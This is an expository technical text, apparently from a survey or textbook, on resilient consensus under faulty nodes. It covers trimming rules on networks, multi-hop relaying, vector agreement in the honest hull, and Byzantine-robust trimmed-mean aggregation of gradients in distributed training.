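The binary hypercube, a common layout for parallel computers, also stalls even without an attacker. A d-dimensional hypercube has 2^d nodes labelled with strings of d bits, with links between nodes whose labels differ in one bit. If we split the nodes by the value of any one bit, each node has exactly one neighbour in the other half. The partition condition requires at least f + 1, so Vaidya and colleagues conclude that the hypercube fails for every f ≥ 1. In the three-dimensional cube, if one half is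 at 0 and the other at 1, each node at 0 receives 0, 0 and 1. With f = 1 it discards one 0 and the 1, and stays at 0. Even in the ten-dimensional hypercube, which has 1,024 nodes with ten neighbours each, every node has only one link across the split.

### Stalls that faulty nodes cause

In the seven-node chord network, node i sends to the next five nodes around a ring, so each node receives from everyone except the node directly after it. For f = 2, this meets both of the simple limits, with n = 3f + 1 and an in-degree of 2f + 1, but it violates the partition condition. Vaidya and colleagues number the nodes 0 to 6 and take F = {5, 6}, L = {0, 2} and R = {1, 3, 4}. No node in L has three in-neighbours in R, and no node in R can have three in L, because L has only two nodes.

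Suppose L starts at 0 and R at 1, and the Byzantine nodes 5 and 6 send −1 to L and 2 to R.

| Node | Own value | Reports received, sorted | Left after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |

Every honest node is left with one report equal to its own value, so no honest node's value changes. The attack depends on sending different values to the two groups. If nodes 5 and 6 each had to send the same number x to everyone, nodes 0 and 1 would both receive 0, 1, 1, x and x. They would be left with the same report after trimming, so they could not both keep their current values.

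Malicious nodes, which send the same value to everyone, need a different weakness in the network to stall trimming. The 3-robust example by LeBlanc and colleagues from the previous section has one, because each of its two groups contains only one node with three in-neighbours outside the group. If those two nodes were honest, each would keep an outside report and its value would start to move, but with f = 2 both can be malicious. The network is not (3,3)-robust, because that would require a third node with three in-neighbours outside its group.

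The positions of the malicious nodes matter as well as their number. In another 3-robust network with seven nodes, malicious nodes at positions 5 and 6 can prevent agreement. If they are at positions 1 and 4 instead, the honest nodes reach agreement with f = 1, because no honest node receives from both.

The fifth example concerns local budgets, for which (2f+1)-robustness is sufficient. LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2f-robust network that fails. For f = 2 it has 18 nodes:

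- a central block of eight fully connected nodes;
- two outer blocks of four fully connected nodes, each linked to a different half of the central block;
- a node x₁ that receives from all four nodes of one outer block, and a node x₂ that receives from all four of the other.

Two nodes in each outer block are malicious, four in total, but no honest node receives from more than two of them. Let x₁ start at 0, x₂ at 1 and the other honest nodes at 0.5. The malicious nodes near x₁ always report 0, and those near x₂ always report 1. Node x₁ therefore receives 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, discards both honest reports and stays at 0, while x₂ stays at 1 for the same reason. The network is 4-robust but not 5-robust, since x₁ and x₂ have only four in-neighbours each. A fifth, honest in-neighbour at 0.5 would make x₁ move.

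### Steering within the honest range

A network that meets all the conditions guarantees agreement on a value in the honest range, but a faulty node can influence which one. Suppose the malicious node in the earlier network of three fully connected nodes always reports the same number x between 0 and 1, and the honest nodes start at 0 and 1. Each honest node keeps x and moves halfway towards it. They stay on opposite sides of x, so this repeats every round and both converge to x. The malicious node can therefore choose any final value between 0 and 1, whereas the average of the honest nodes' starting values is 0.5.

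LeBlanc and colleagues say the same of the malicious node in their 14-node simulation, but it doesn't hold exactly in every network. Once all honest values are on the same side of a lone stubborn node's value, its neighbours discard its reports as extreme. If we add a third honest node at 0 to the small network, making the honest average 0.33, a stubborn node at 1 brings the others only to about 0.47. A malicious node that adapts can do slightly better by setting its value in each round a fraction s of the way from the lowest to the highest honest value. The honest nodes then converge to s/2, so it can choose any result from 0 to 0.5, but none higher.

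Adding honest nodes can reduce this influence, but no layout removes it, because a faulty node can always misstate its starting value and then follow the rules. Trimming can also miss the honest average even when no node is faulty, as it did with the rain gauges.

Staying in range may not be enough for robots. *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks* (Dibaji and Ishii, 2017) applies trimming to vehicles that have both a position and a velocity. Its safety interval limits the honest vehicles' positions but not their velocities, so they may move faster than they did at the start.

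### Denser and intermittent links

The most direct repair is to add links. Vaidya and colleagues describe a "core network" in which 2f + 1 nodes are all linked to one another and every other node is linked to all of them. It satisfies the partition condition whenever n > 3f. To tolerate two Byzantine nodes among eight (f = 2), it needs 25 two-way links, compared with 20 in the two groups of four. For seven nodes and the same f, it needs 20 of the 21 possible links. Vaidya and colleagues conjecture that no two-way network of 3f + 1 nodes can satisfy the condition with fewer links than the core network.

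A core network uses a smaller share of the possible links as it grows. With 100 nodes and f = 2, it uses 485 of 4,950. However, each of the five core nodes has 99 neighbours, which may be too many for a radio or a small processor to handle.

The extra links don't have to be permanent. As the previous section described, W-MSR still reaches agreement, though more slowly, if the network is sufficiently robust at least once every T rounds, for some fixed T. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this also holds for local fault budgets and Byzantine nodes if the network is (2f+1)-robust in those rounds. However, a local budget must hold in every round, so a moving robot must never have more than f faulty in-neighbours.

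### Relaying reports over several hops

If links cannot be added, nodes can relay their neighbours' reports. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) extends W-MSR in this way. Each report carries the list of nodes it has passed through, and a node uses reports that have travelled at most l hops.

Discarding the f largest and f smallest reports is no longer safe, because a single malicious node can falsify its own value and every value it relays. In the paper's example with f = 1, node 1 holds 2 and receives 4, 100 and 10 directly from nodes 2, 3 and 5. These three nodes also relay node 4's value of 8, but node 3 is malicious and relays it as 100. If node 1 discarded only the largest report, one false 100 would remain and its average would be 22.

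The multi-hop rule instead discards as many extreme reports as f nodes could have produced. Node 1 works down from the largest report, finding the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one node on each report's path. Node 3 is on the paths of both reports of 100, so it is enough to cover them. Including the next report, 10 from node 5, would require two nodes, which is more than f. Node 1 therefore discards both 100s and averages 2, 4, 8, 8 and 10 to get 6.4.

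The network condition likewise counts paths into a node from outside its group, rather than the node's in-neighbours there. These paths must have at most l hops, share no node except the receiver, and have no faulty intermediate nodes. With this change, (f+1, f+1)-robustness is again necessary and sufficient to tolerate up to f malicious nodes.

Yuan and Ishii (2025), in *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks*, prove corresponding results for nodes that hold whole numbers. Rounding can also cause a stall. For example, a node at 7 that computes an average of 6.8 and always rounds up stays at 7. Their nodes therefore round at random, so 6.8 becomes 7 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. Under the same network condition as before, the honest nodes reach exactly the same number with probability 1.

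Simulations in the two papers include networks on which one-hop trimming fails:

| Network | Malicious nodes | Hops used when honest nodes agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of four nodes | 1 | 2 |
| Directed network of six nodes | 1 | 2 |
| Ring of eight nodes | 1 | 4 |
| Two sets of six, each node linked to all of the other set | 3 | 2 |

The malicious nodes in these tests falsified relayed values as well as their own. The last network fails with one hop for the same reason as the two groups of four. If it is split into halves with three nodes from each set, every node has only three neighbours in the other half and may discard all of them when f = 3.

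The number of hops can be large. Yuan and Ishii show that a ring of n nodes tolerates one malicious node with ⌈(n − 1)/2⌉ hops, or 50 for 100 nodes. For Byzantine nodes on two-way networks, unlimited relaying reduces the requirement to n > 3f and connectivity of at least 2f + 1. The two groups of four then tolerate two Byzantine nodes, and the ten-dimensional hypercube tolerates four.

However far reports travel, honest nodes must still outnumber malicious ones, and every node needs at least 2f in-neighbours, or 2f + 1 if the faulty nodes are Byzantine. A ring therefore cannot tolerate even one Byzantine node, because each node has only two neighbours.

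Delays also strengthen malicious nodes. If a malicious node changes its value often and its messages take different times to arrive, its neighbours may be using different values at the same moment, as if it were Byzantine. Yuan and Ishii therefore assume the stricter condition for Byzantine nodes when they prove agreement under delays.

Relaying requires extra messages, computation and local knowledge. Each node must know the layout of the network up to l hops away, and a local limit on faults must now count every faulty node within that distance. Alternatives can require even more work. An earlier method for yes-or-no values sends every report through the whole network and tries each possible set of faulty nodes in turn, which could take 220 phases for twelve nodes and three faults.

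Yuan and Ishii's *Event-triggered Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* reduces the traffic by letting a node transmit only when its value has moved by more than a threshold since its last message. Nodes can send even fewer messages by holding relayed reports until they have a new value of their own to send. The scheme significantly reduced transmissions in simulation, but in general it only brings the honest nodes' values within a fixed distance of each other.

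### Trusted nodes

A designer can also protect a few nodes so well that the others may assume they always follow the protocol. Yuan and Ishii cite earlier work that uses such trusted nodes to make sparse networks more robust. If neighbours know which node is trusted, they can exempt it from trimming. In the two groups of four, one trusted node at 1 would be enough to start moving its two neighbours at 0. Because of the exemption, however, an attacker who takes over a trusted node can send values far outside the honest range, and its neighbours will average them in.

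*Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2018) studies leaders that hold a chosen value, possibly outside the range of the other nodes' starting values. The followers do not recognise the leaders, so they trim their reports like any others. At least f + 1 leaders are necessary, because followers that agree on another value would discard the reports of f or fewer leaders.

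Placing f + 1 leaders in a robust network is still not enough. Robustness requires only one of two groups to receive enough from the other, and that group may be the leaders, which ignore what they receive. Usevitch and Panagou prove that strong (2f+1)-robustness with respect to the leaders is sufficient, even if some leaders are faulty. If the leaders are trusted, a slightly weaker condition is sufficient.

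*Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) combines trusted nodes with relaying. The leaders are secure, and their direct followers know which nodes are leaders. The honest followers use multi-hop trimming to track a changing reference value to within a given error.

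## Trimming vectors coordinate by coordinate

Trimming requires values that a node can sort from smallest to largest. Many reports are vectors, such as a robot's position, a list of probabilities or a gradient, and vectors have no such order. For example, (1, 0) is neither larger nor smaller than (0, 1). Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint* that sorting by distance does not solve the problem. A false vector can have an ordinary length and point in the wrong direction.

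A node usually trims vectors one coordinate at a time. It takes the trimmed mean of the first coordinates of all the vectors it received, then of the second coordinates, and so on. If at most f vectors are false, the one-dimensional guarantee applies to each coordinate, so each coordinate of the output lies between the smallest and largest honest values for it. Together, these ranges form a box with sides parallel to the axes, called the honest box.

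The honest box usually contains vectors outside the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three points is a triangle. For single numbers, the honest hull and the honest range are the same.

Suppose three honest nodes report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a faulty node reports (0, 0, 0), and f = 1. In each coordinate, the receiver gets one 1 and three 0s. It discards the 1 and one of the 0s, so its output is (0, 0, 0). But the coordinates of every weighted average of the honest vectors sum to 1, so the output is outside the convex hull of the honest vectors.

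This can happen without any false report. If the fourth node is honest and reports (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), trimming leaves 0 and 1/3 in each coordinate. The output is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), whose coordinates sum to only 1/2.

### When the honest box is enough

If the vectors are probabilities for three outcomes, neither output is a probability distribution. Rescaling (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) gives equal thirds, but no rescaling can make (0, 0, 0) sum to 1. If the vectors are plans for dividing a budget among three projects, the trimmed plan leaves money unspent.

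Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, point out that the acceptable solutions to many optimisation problems form a convex set, which contains every weighted average of its members. If each honest node proposes an acceptable solution, any point in the honest hull is also acceptable, but a point in the honest box may not be. Abbas and colleagues give the example of robots that must meet without leaving the convex region in which they started. If they trim their x and y coordinates separately, they may meet outside it. Even a point in the hull may violate constraints that aren't convex. For example, if half the robots plan to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a robot that follows the average plan may hit it.

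The honest box is enough when each coordinate has its own limits, as with a temperature and a humidity reading. Melnyk (2026) notes in *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* that working coordinate by coordinate tolerates as many faults as the one-dimensional method and can halve the spread in every round. But the result depends on the choice of axes. If the honest vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the honest box is a square, but turning the axes by 45 degrees shrinks it to the segment between the two points.

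### Agreement inside the honest hull

Mendes and Herlihy, and Vaidya and Garg, worked out in 2013 how nodes can agree on a vector inside the honest hull. In Vaidya and Garg's synchronous algorithm, all nodes have direct links to one another. They first broadcast their vectors with a procedure that gives every honest node the same list of n vectors. Each node then finds the safe area, which is the region shared by the hulls of all subsets of n − f vectors on the list. At least one of these subsets is entirely honest, so the safe area lies inside the honest hull. All honest nodes use a fixed rule to choose the same point in it.

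A point outside the safe area might be invalid, because any of the subsets might be the honest one. In one dimension, the safe area runs from the (f+1)th smallest value to the (f+1)th largest, which is the range that trimming leaves. The safe area therefore extends trimming to vectors without depending on the choice of axes.

With too few nodes, the safe area can be empty. In the four-node example, leaving out (1, 0, 0) forces the first coordinate to be 0, and leaving out (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) does the same for the second or third. The only point left is (0, 0, 0), which is excluded because leaving out that vector requires the coordinates to sum to 1. No rule could have guaranteed a point in the honest hull with these four nodes, so the failure was not specific to trimming.

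Vaidya and Garg use the same construction in p dimensions to show that p + 1 nodes cannot tolerate one fault. Letting each node simulate f others, as in the argument for 3f nodes, extends the result to f faults. Agreement in the honest hull therefore requires

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (p + 1)f + 1).

This number is also sufficient. By Tverberg's theorem, any (p + 1)f + 1 points in p dimensions can be divided into f + 1 groups whose hulls share at least one point. At most f vectors are false, so at least one group is entirely honest, and the shared point lies in the honest hull. That point is also in the safe area, because leaving out any f vectors leaves at least one group intact.

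Suppose a fifth node joins the example and honestly reports (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). We can put the first three vectors in one group and (0, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the other. The convex hulls of both groups contain (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is the only point in the safe area. Trimming each coordinate would instead give (1/9, 1/9, 1/9).

In two dimensions, the bound is still 3f + 1, and in three it is 4f + 1. Tolerating a single fault would take 202 nodes for a vector with 200 coordinates, and more than a billion for a model with a billion parameters. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the safe-area method "only of theoretical interest" for its training setting.

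Asynchronous networks need n ≥ (p + 2)f + 1. Nodes can still use Tverberg's theorem when some pairs of them have no direct link. In *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013), each node finds a shared point for every set of (p + 1)f + 1 vectors it has received. The exact condition on the network is less clear than for single numbers, because the known necessary and sufficient conditions differ.

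### Finding a safe point

Computing a point in the safe area is a linear programming problem with a group of constraints for every subset of n − f vectors. Five nodes with f = 1 have five such subsets, but 41 nodes with f = 10 have about 1.1 billion. Dotan, Stern and Zohar note in *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) that both of the original asynchronous solutions require exponential computation.

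Abbas and colleagues instead use a centerpoint, which extends the median to higher dimensions. Any flat boundary leaves at least n/(p + 1) of the n vectors on the centerpoint's side. If f is smaller than n/(p + 1), at least one of those vectors is honest. So no flat boundary can separate the centerpoint from all the honest vectors, which means the centerpoint lies in their convex hull.

Exact centerpoints are also hard to compute in high dimensions, and quick approximations tolerate fewer faults. With 2,000 vectors in ten dimensions, an exact centerpoint could in principle tolerate 181 false ones. For n vectors in p dimensions, an approximate method based on Tverberg's theorem tolerates about n/2^p, which here means one. Abbas and colleagues set out to improve on this method. Approximate centerpoints tolerate on the order of n/p².

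Dutta and Pisula (2026) improve it further, to the order of n/(p log p log log p), in *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension*. Their randomised algorithm keeps a set of candidate points and repeatedly replaces one of them with a point that lies deep inside a small random sample, so candidates near the edge gradually disappear. This makes computation feasible in more dimensions, but no algorithm can exceed the limit of n/(p + 1), so the algorithm does not help when a model has more parameters than there are nodes.

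### Faster convergence

Nodes that need only approximate agreement can repeatedly exchange vectors and move to a point in their safe areas. The choice of point determines how fast they converge. The rates below are from Melnyk, with the number of rounds each would take to shrink the spread by a factor of 1,000 when n = 100 and p = 10. The rules use different measures of spread, so the comparison is approximate.

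| Rule | Output stays in | Factor per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional agreement in each coordinate | Honest box | 1/2 | 10 |
| Vaidya and Garg | Honest hull | 1 − 1/n | 688 |
| Mendes and Herlihy | Honest hull | (1/2)^(1/p) | 100 |
| MidExtremes (2018) | Honest hull | √(7/8) | 104 |
| BallMidpoint (2026) | Honest hull | 1/√2 | 20 |

MidExtremes chooses the midpoint between the two points of the safe area that are farthest apart. Melnyk's BallMidpoint chooses the centre of the smallest ball containing the safe area. An extra exchange prevents a faulty node from getting different nodes to accept different vectors, so all the nodes' safe areas share some point z.

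The rate follows from a short geometric argument. Let C and R be the centre and radius of the smallest ball around the current honest vectors, and let c and r be the same for one node's safe area. Since z is in that safe area, |c − z| ≤ r. The safe area also touches its own ball somewhere on the side facing away from C, and that point is still within R of C, so |c − C|² + r² ≤ R². Combining the two gives

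|c − z|² + |c − C|² ≤ R².

If m is the midpoint between C and z, the left side equals 2|c − m|² + |C − z|²/2, so c is within R/√2 of m. The same m works for every honest node, so all their new vectors lie in a ball of radius R/√2. Melnyk also constructs attacks that keep the rate this slow, so a better analysis of BallMidpoint could not prove a faster one.

### The honest hull and the honest average

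A point in the honest hull can be far from the honest average. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) measure this distance in units of the radius of the smallest ball that contains the averages of all subsets of n − f vectors. This radius reflects the uncertainty about which nodes are faulty. The best possible guarantee for a rule that stays in the honest hull is on the order of 2p units. A rule that trims each coordinate and also stays within the box around those averages guarantees a distance of at most 2√p units.

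The construction for the hull shows why the stronger validity condition can give a worse estimate. Take p = 10, f = 1 and twelve nodes. Ten honest nodes report vectors of ones, except that each has 1.01 in a different coordinate. One honest node and one faulty node report all zeros. Any of the ten vectors could be the false one, and none of them is a weighted average of the others and zero, so a safe point cannot give weight to any of them. The safe area therefore contains only the zero vector, although ten of the eleven honest nodes report values near 1. Trimming each coordinate gives 0.9 everywhere, close to the honest average of 0.91.

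### Relaxed validity

The honest hull requires too many nodes in high dimensions, and the honest box can permit outputs far from every honest vector. Xiang and Vaidya (2016), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, looked for conditions in between. One option is to require that the output, restricted to any k coordinates, lie in the hull of the honest vectors restricted to the same coordinates. For k = 1 this is the honest box, which needs 3f + 1 nodes, but k = 2 already needs (p + 1)f + 1, as many as the full hull.

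Allowing the output to lie within a fixed distance of the hull doesn't reduce the number of nodes required either, because honest vectors may be so far apart that the allowance is negligible. Xiang and Vaidya need fewer nodes because they let the allowance grow with the distances between honest vectors. Their nodes choose the point that minimizes the largest distance to any possible honest hull. In the four-node example, this point is about (0.21, 0.21, 0.21), which is 0.21 from the honest hull, whereas (0, 0, 0) is 0.58 from it.

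*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hull with the smallest ball around the honest vectors. Keeping the output inside this ball still requires more nodes as the dimension grows. But if the ball's radius may increase by a factor of just under √2, a server can meet the condition in any dimension whenever n > 2f. Keeping the output inside the honest box guarantees only a factor of √p, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

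Nodes without a server can also reach approximate agreement under such a condition. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs only n > 3f, whatever the dimension. Each node draws the smallest ball around every subset of at least n − f vectors. Any three subsets together leave out at most 3f vectors, so they share at least one vector, which lies in all three balls. There may still be no point common to all the balls, but Milentijević and Schmid prove that there is one if every radius grows by a factor of √(3/2), about 1.22.

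The honest nodes then choose their new vectors from this common region. Their outputs stay within √6 (about 2.45) times the original honest ball's radius of its centre. In each round, the radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors falls to at most √3/2 (about 87 per cent) of its previous value. An asynchronous version needs n > 4f and allows outputs up to 6.3 times the original radius from the centre.

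These conditions limit the output's distance from the honest vectors but don't preserve constraints such as a fixed sum. In the four-node example, the smallest ball around the honest vectors has a radius of 0.82, and (0, 0, 0) is only 0.58 from its centre. The output (0, 0, 0) therefore satisfies ball validity, even without enlarging the ball, although it isn't a probability distribution.

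## Trimmed means of gradients in distributed training

Gradients usually have far more coordinates than there are workers, so the server cannot guarantee an output inside the convex hull of the honest workers' gradients. But gradients do not have to satisfy a constraint across coordinates, such as a fixed sum, so the server only needs an output close to the honest average. Trimming each coordinate separately can provide that with little computation.

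Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the algorithm that has since become standard. In each round, as is usual in distributed training, n workers send the server gradients computed at the current parameters x. The server takes the trimmed mean of each coordinate, discarding the f largest and f smallest values, and moves x a small step opposite to the resulting vector. If x leaves the permitted region, the server replaces it with the nearest point inside.

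Suppose four honest workers send (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 3) and (2, 4), a Byzantine worker sends (−100, 4.2), and f = 1. In the first coordinate, the server discards −100 and 3 and averages 1, 2 and 2 to get 1.67. In the second, it discards 3 and 5 and averages 4, 4 and 4.2 to get 4.07. The honest workers' averages are 2 and 4. The server trims each coordinate separately, without judging whether a whole vector is false, so it can drop a worker's value in one coordinate and use that worker's value in the next.

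### Error rates when all workers draw from the same data

Yin and colleagues assume that each worker holds m data points, drawn independently from one distribution. They measure how far the trained parameters end up from the best possible ones. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at no less than a fixed rate in every direction, this distance is of order

δ/√m + 1/√(nm),

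where δ is the share of Byzantine workers. The expression leaves out logarithms and the number of parameters.

The second term is the ordinary sampling error of nm data points, which would remain even if every worker were honest. The first term is the bias that Byzantine workers can introduce. One honest worker's gradient has a sampling error of order 1/√m, so a false gradient within a range of that width can be indistinguishable from an honest one, and false gradients make up a share δ of the total.

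With 100 workers, 10,000 data points each and δ = 0.1, both terms are 0.001. Raising the number of workers to 10,000 cuts the second term to 0.0001 but leaves the first at 0.001. Once δ exceeds 1/√n, adding workers hardly helps unless it lowers the Byzantine share, while more data per worker reduces both terms.

Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate for strongly convex losses, however much the workers communicate. An earlier method from 2017, which grouped workers into batches, fell short of this limit because its rate had √δ in place of δ. When 1 per cent of workers are Byzantine, √δ is ten times as large as δ. The main difficulty in bounding the error is that workers reuse the same data in every round, so their errors are not independent between rounds. Yin and colleagues therefore bound the error for all possible parameter values at once.

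Taking the median of each coordinate adds a third term, 1/m, because an honest worker's gradient may have a skewed distribution, whose median differs from its mean. Averaging over more data points reduces the skew, so the term is negligible when each worker holds plenty of data. With 10,000 workers and only 100 data points each, however, it is 0.01, ten times the ordinary sampling error.

The rate for the trimmed mean requires that extreme gradients be rare. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the variance is bounded in every direction. Under this weaker assumption, the error from Byzantine workers can grow with √(δp) for coordinate-wise trimming, where p is the number of parameters, while the best rules achieve √δ. For a model with a million parameters, the two rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

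The number of parameters matters much less if only a few of them differ from zero. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, study linear models with p parameters, of which at most s are non-zero. Their server has data of its own. It uses the trimmed gradient to correct its own loss, then minimises that loss plus a penalty that sets small parameters to zero. After enough rounds, the error is of order

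√(s log p / (nm)) + β√(s log p / m),

where β is the share of reports that the server trims from each end. With p = 10,000 and s = 10, s log p is about 92, so the error is roughly a tenth of what a rate with √p would give. The method needs a good starting estimate, and the rounds only bring improvement if m is larger than about (s log p)², or 8,500 data points per worker in this example. The second term contains the trimmed share β instead of the true Byzantine share, so excessive trimming weakens the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true share is usually unknown.

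### Why false gradients need no size limit

The two terms in the rate by Yin and colleagues follow from a simple bound that involves no probability. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, prove a version of it. Let θ be the true value of one coordinate of the gradient. Suppose that the average of the honest reports is within V of θ, that every single honest report is within U of θ, and that b ≤ f reports are false. Then the trimmed mean is within

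[(n − b)V + 3fU] / (n − 2f)

of θ.

The proof adds up the deviations from θ of all the reports that survive trimming. This sum equals the total deviation of all honest reports, minus that of the honest reports the server discarded, plus that of the false reports that survived.

- The n − b honest reports have an average deviation of at most V, so together they contribute at most (n − b)V.
- The server discards 2f reports in all, so at most 2f of them are honest, and each deviates by at most U.
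- At most f false reports survive. By the pairing argument, each lies between two honest reports, so it too deviates by at most U.

Dividing the total by the n − 2f remaining reports gives the bound. It holds whatever values the false reports take, because trimming removes every report outside the honest range, and any report inside that range deviates by at most U.

If honest workers differ only through sampling, V is of order 1/√(nm) and U is of order 1/√m up to a logarithmic factor. When f/n is well below one half, 3f/(n − 2f) is of the same order as f/n. If f/n is also close to the true share δ, the bound has the same two terms as the rate.

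### A general measure of robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define a measure that applies to any aggregation rule. A rule F has robustness constant κ if, for any n vectors and any n − f of them that might be the honest ones,

(distance from F's output to their average)² ≤ κ × (their average squared distance from that average).

The error is thus at most κ times the spread of the honest vectors, whichever vectors are honest and whatever the others contain. A smaller κ means a better rule. For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues prove that

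κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

Squared distances add up over coordinates, so it is enough to prove this for single numbers. As in the previous proof, the difference between the trimmed mean and the honest average comes from at most 3f deviations: those of at most f false reports that survive trimming and at most 2f honest reports that are discarded. Every surviving false report lies between two discarded honest reports, at least one of which is at least as far from the honest average. Including the false reports therefore at most doubles the sum of squared deviations, and this 2 times the 3 from the 3f deviations gives the factor of 6.

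No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose ten hospitals train a model in which one parameter, x, describes the effect of a drug that only two of them use. The best value of x for those two is 1, and their gradient is x − 1. The value of x makes no difference to the other eight, so their gradient is 0. At x = 0, the server receives −1 twice and 0 eight times. With f = 2, trimming discards both reports of −1 and two of the zeros, and the average of the rest is 0. So x stays at 0 and the model never learns the drug's effect, even if all ten hospitals are honest. Plain averaging would give −0.2 and move x towards 1.

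A different rule would not solve the problem. If the two hospitals that use the drug are Byzantine, the eight honest reports are all 0 and have no spread, so any rule with a finite κ must return 0. If two of the other hospitals are Byzantine instead, the rule receives the same ten reports and still returns 0, but the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625 and the honest spread is 0.1875. Their ratio is 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 10 and f = 2.

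The table compares the trimmed mean with two other rules for 100 workers. Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues, returns a single worker's vector. The variant that Allouah and colleagues analyse selects the vector with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors, itself included.

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
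| Median of each coordinate | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |

The trimmed mean has a large advantage over the median and Krum when few workers are Byzantine, because its κ shrinks more than theirs as f falls. Suppose five honest workers report −1, five report 1, and one Byzantine worker also reports 1. The honest average is 0, but the median and Krum both return 1 because six of the eleven reports are 1. The trimmed mean with f = 1 returns 0.11. It loses its advantage as f approaches n/2, because it then also relies on a few central values. Mixing each gradient with its nearest neighbours before aggregation can give all three rules a κ of the best possible order.

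The constants do not depend on the number of parameters, p, but they multiply a spread that does. If each coordinate has the same variance, the total spread grows in proportion to p.

### Heterogeneous data

Workers with different data have different gradients even if each holds unlimited data, so heterogeneity leaves an error that further training cannot remove. Let G² be an upper limit, at every x, on the average squared distance between honest workers' gradients and the honest average. Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds the server can find parameters at which the squared length of the honest gradient is at most

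4κG² + 4L(initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T,

where L limits how quickly the gradient changes. The second term vanishes with more rounds, but the first remains. For 100 workers and f = 10 the first term is about 3.4G² for the trimmed mean. The known lower limit for any algorithm is about 0.03G², so the two are of the same order in f/n but differ by a factor of about 100.

Wu and Shi use a small example to show why some error is unavoidable. Three workers report, without noise, that the best values for their own data are −1, 0 and 1, and one of the workers is Byzantine. If the third worker is Byzantine, the honest average is −0.5, and if the first is, the honest average is 0.5. Any fixed rule must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of these cases.

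Heterogeneity also lowers the share of Byzantine workers that training can tolerate. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, use a more flexible limit on the honest spread, G² + B² × (squared length of the honest average gradient). The B² term allows workers to disagree more when the model is far from its optimum. With a rule of constant κ, the squared error of the server's gradient is then at most κG² plus κB² times the squared length of the true gradient. If κB² reaches 1, the error can be as large as the gradient itself and cancel it. Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f), a guarantee that κB² stays below 1 requires

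f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Gaucher and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can tolerate more than this share of Byzantine workers. The limit is one half if B = 0 and one fifth if B² = 3. The ten hospitals reach the one-fifth limit if two that don't use the drug are Byzantine, because the honest average gradient is then (x − 1)/4 and the honest spread is exactly three times the square of that average. With f = 1, the server would keep one of the two informative reports, and x would slowly approach 1. The trimmed mean's guarantee is stricter because its constant is larger. With 100 workers and f = 10, it requires B² below about 1.2, while the general limit is 8.

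Gaucher and colleagues treat the trimmed gradient as a true gradient with a bounded error, which lets them apply existing theory on optimisation with inexact gradients. For strongly convex losses, ordinary gradient descent approaches the minimum at a steady rate until the excess loss is about κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)), where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss.

They also study accelerated methods, which reuse earlier steps to save rounds. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, gradient descent needs on the order of 100 rounds to reduce the excess loss by a fixed factor, while an accelerated method needs about ten. Their accelerated method reaches a final error of the same order as gradient descent but tolerates less relative error in the gradient. In the worst case, the tolerable share of Byzantine workers falls from the order of 1/100 to 1/1,000.

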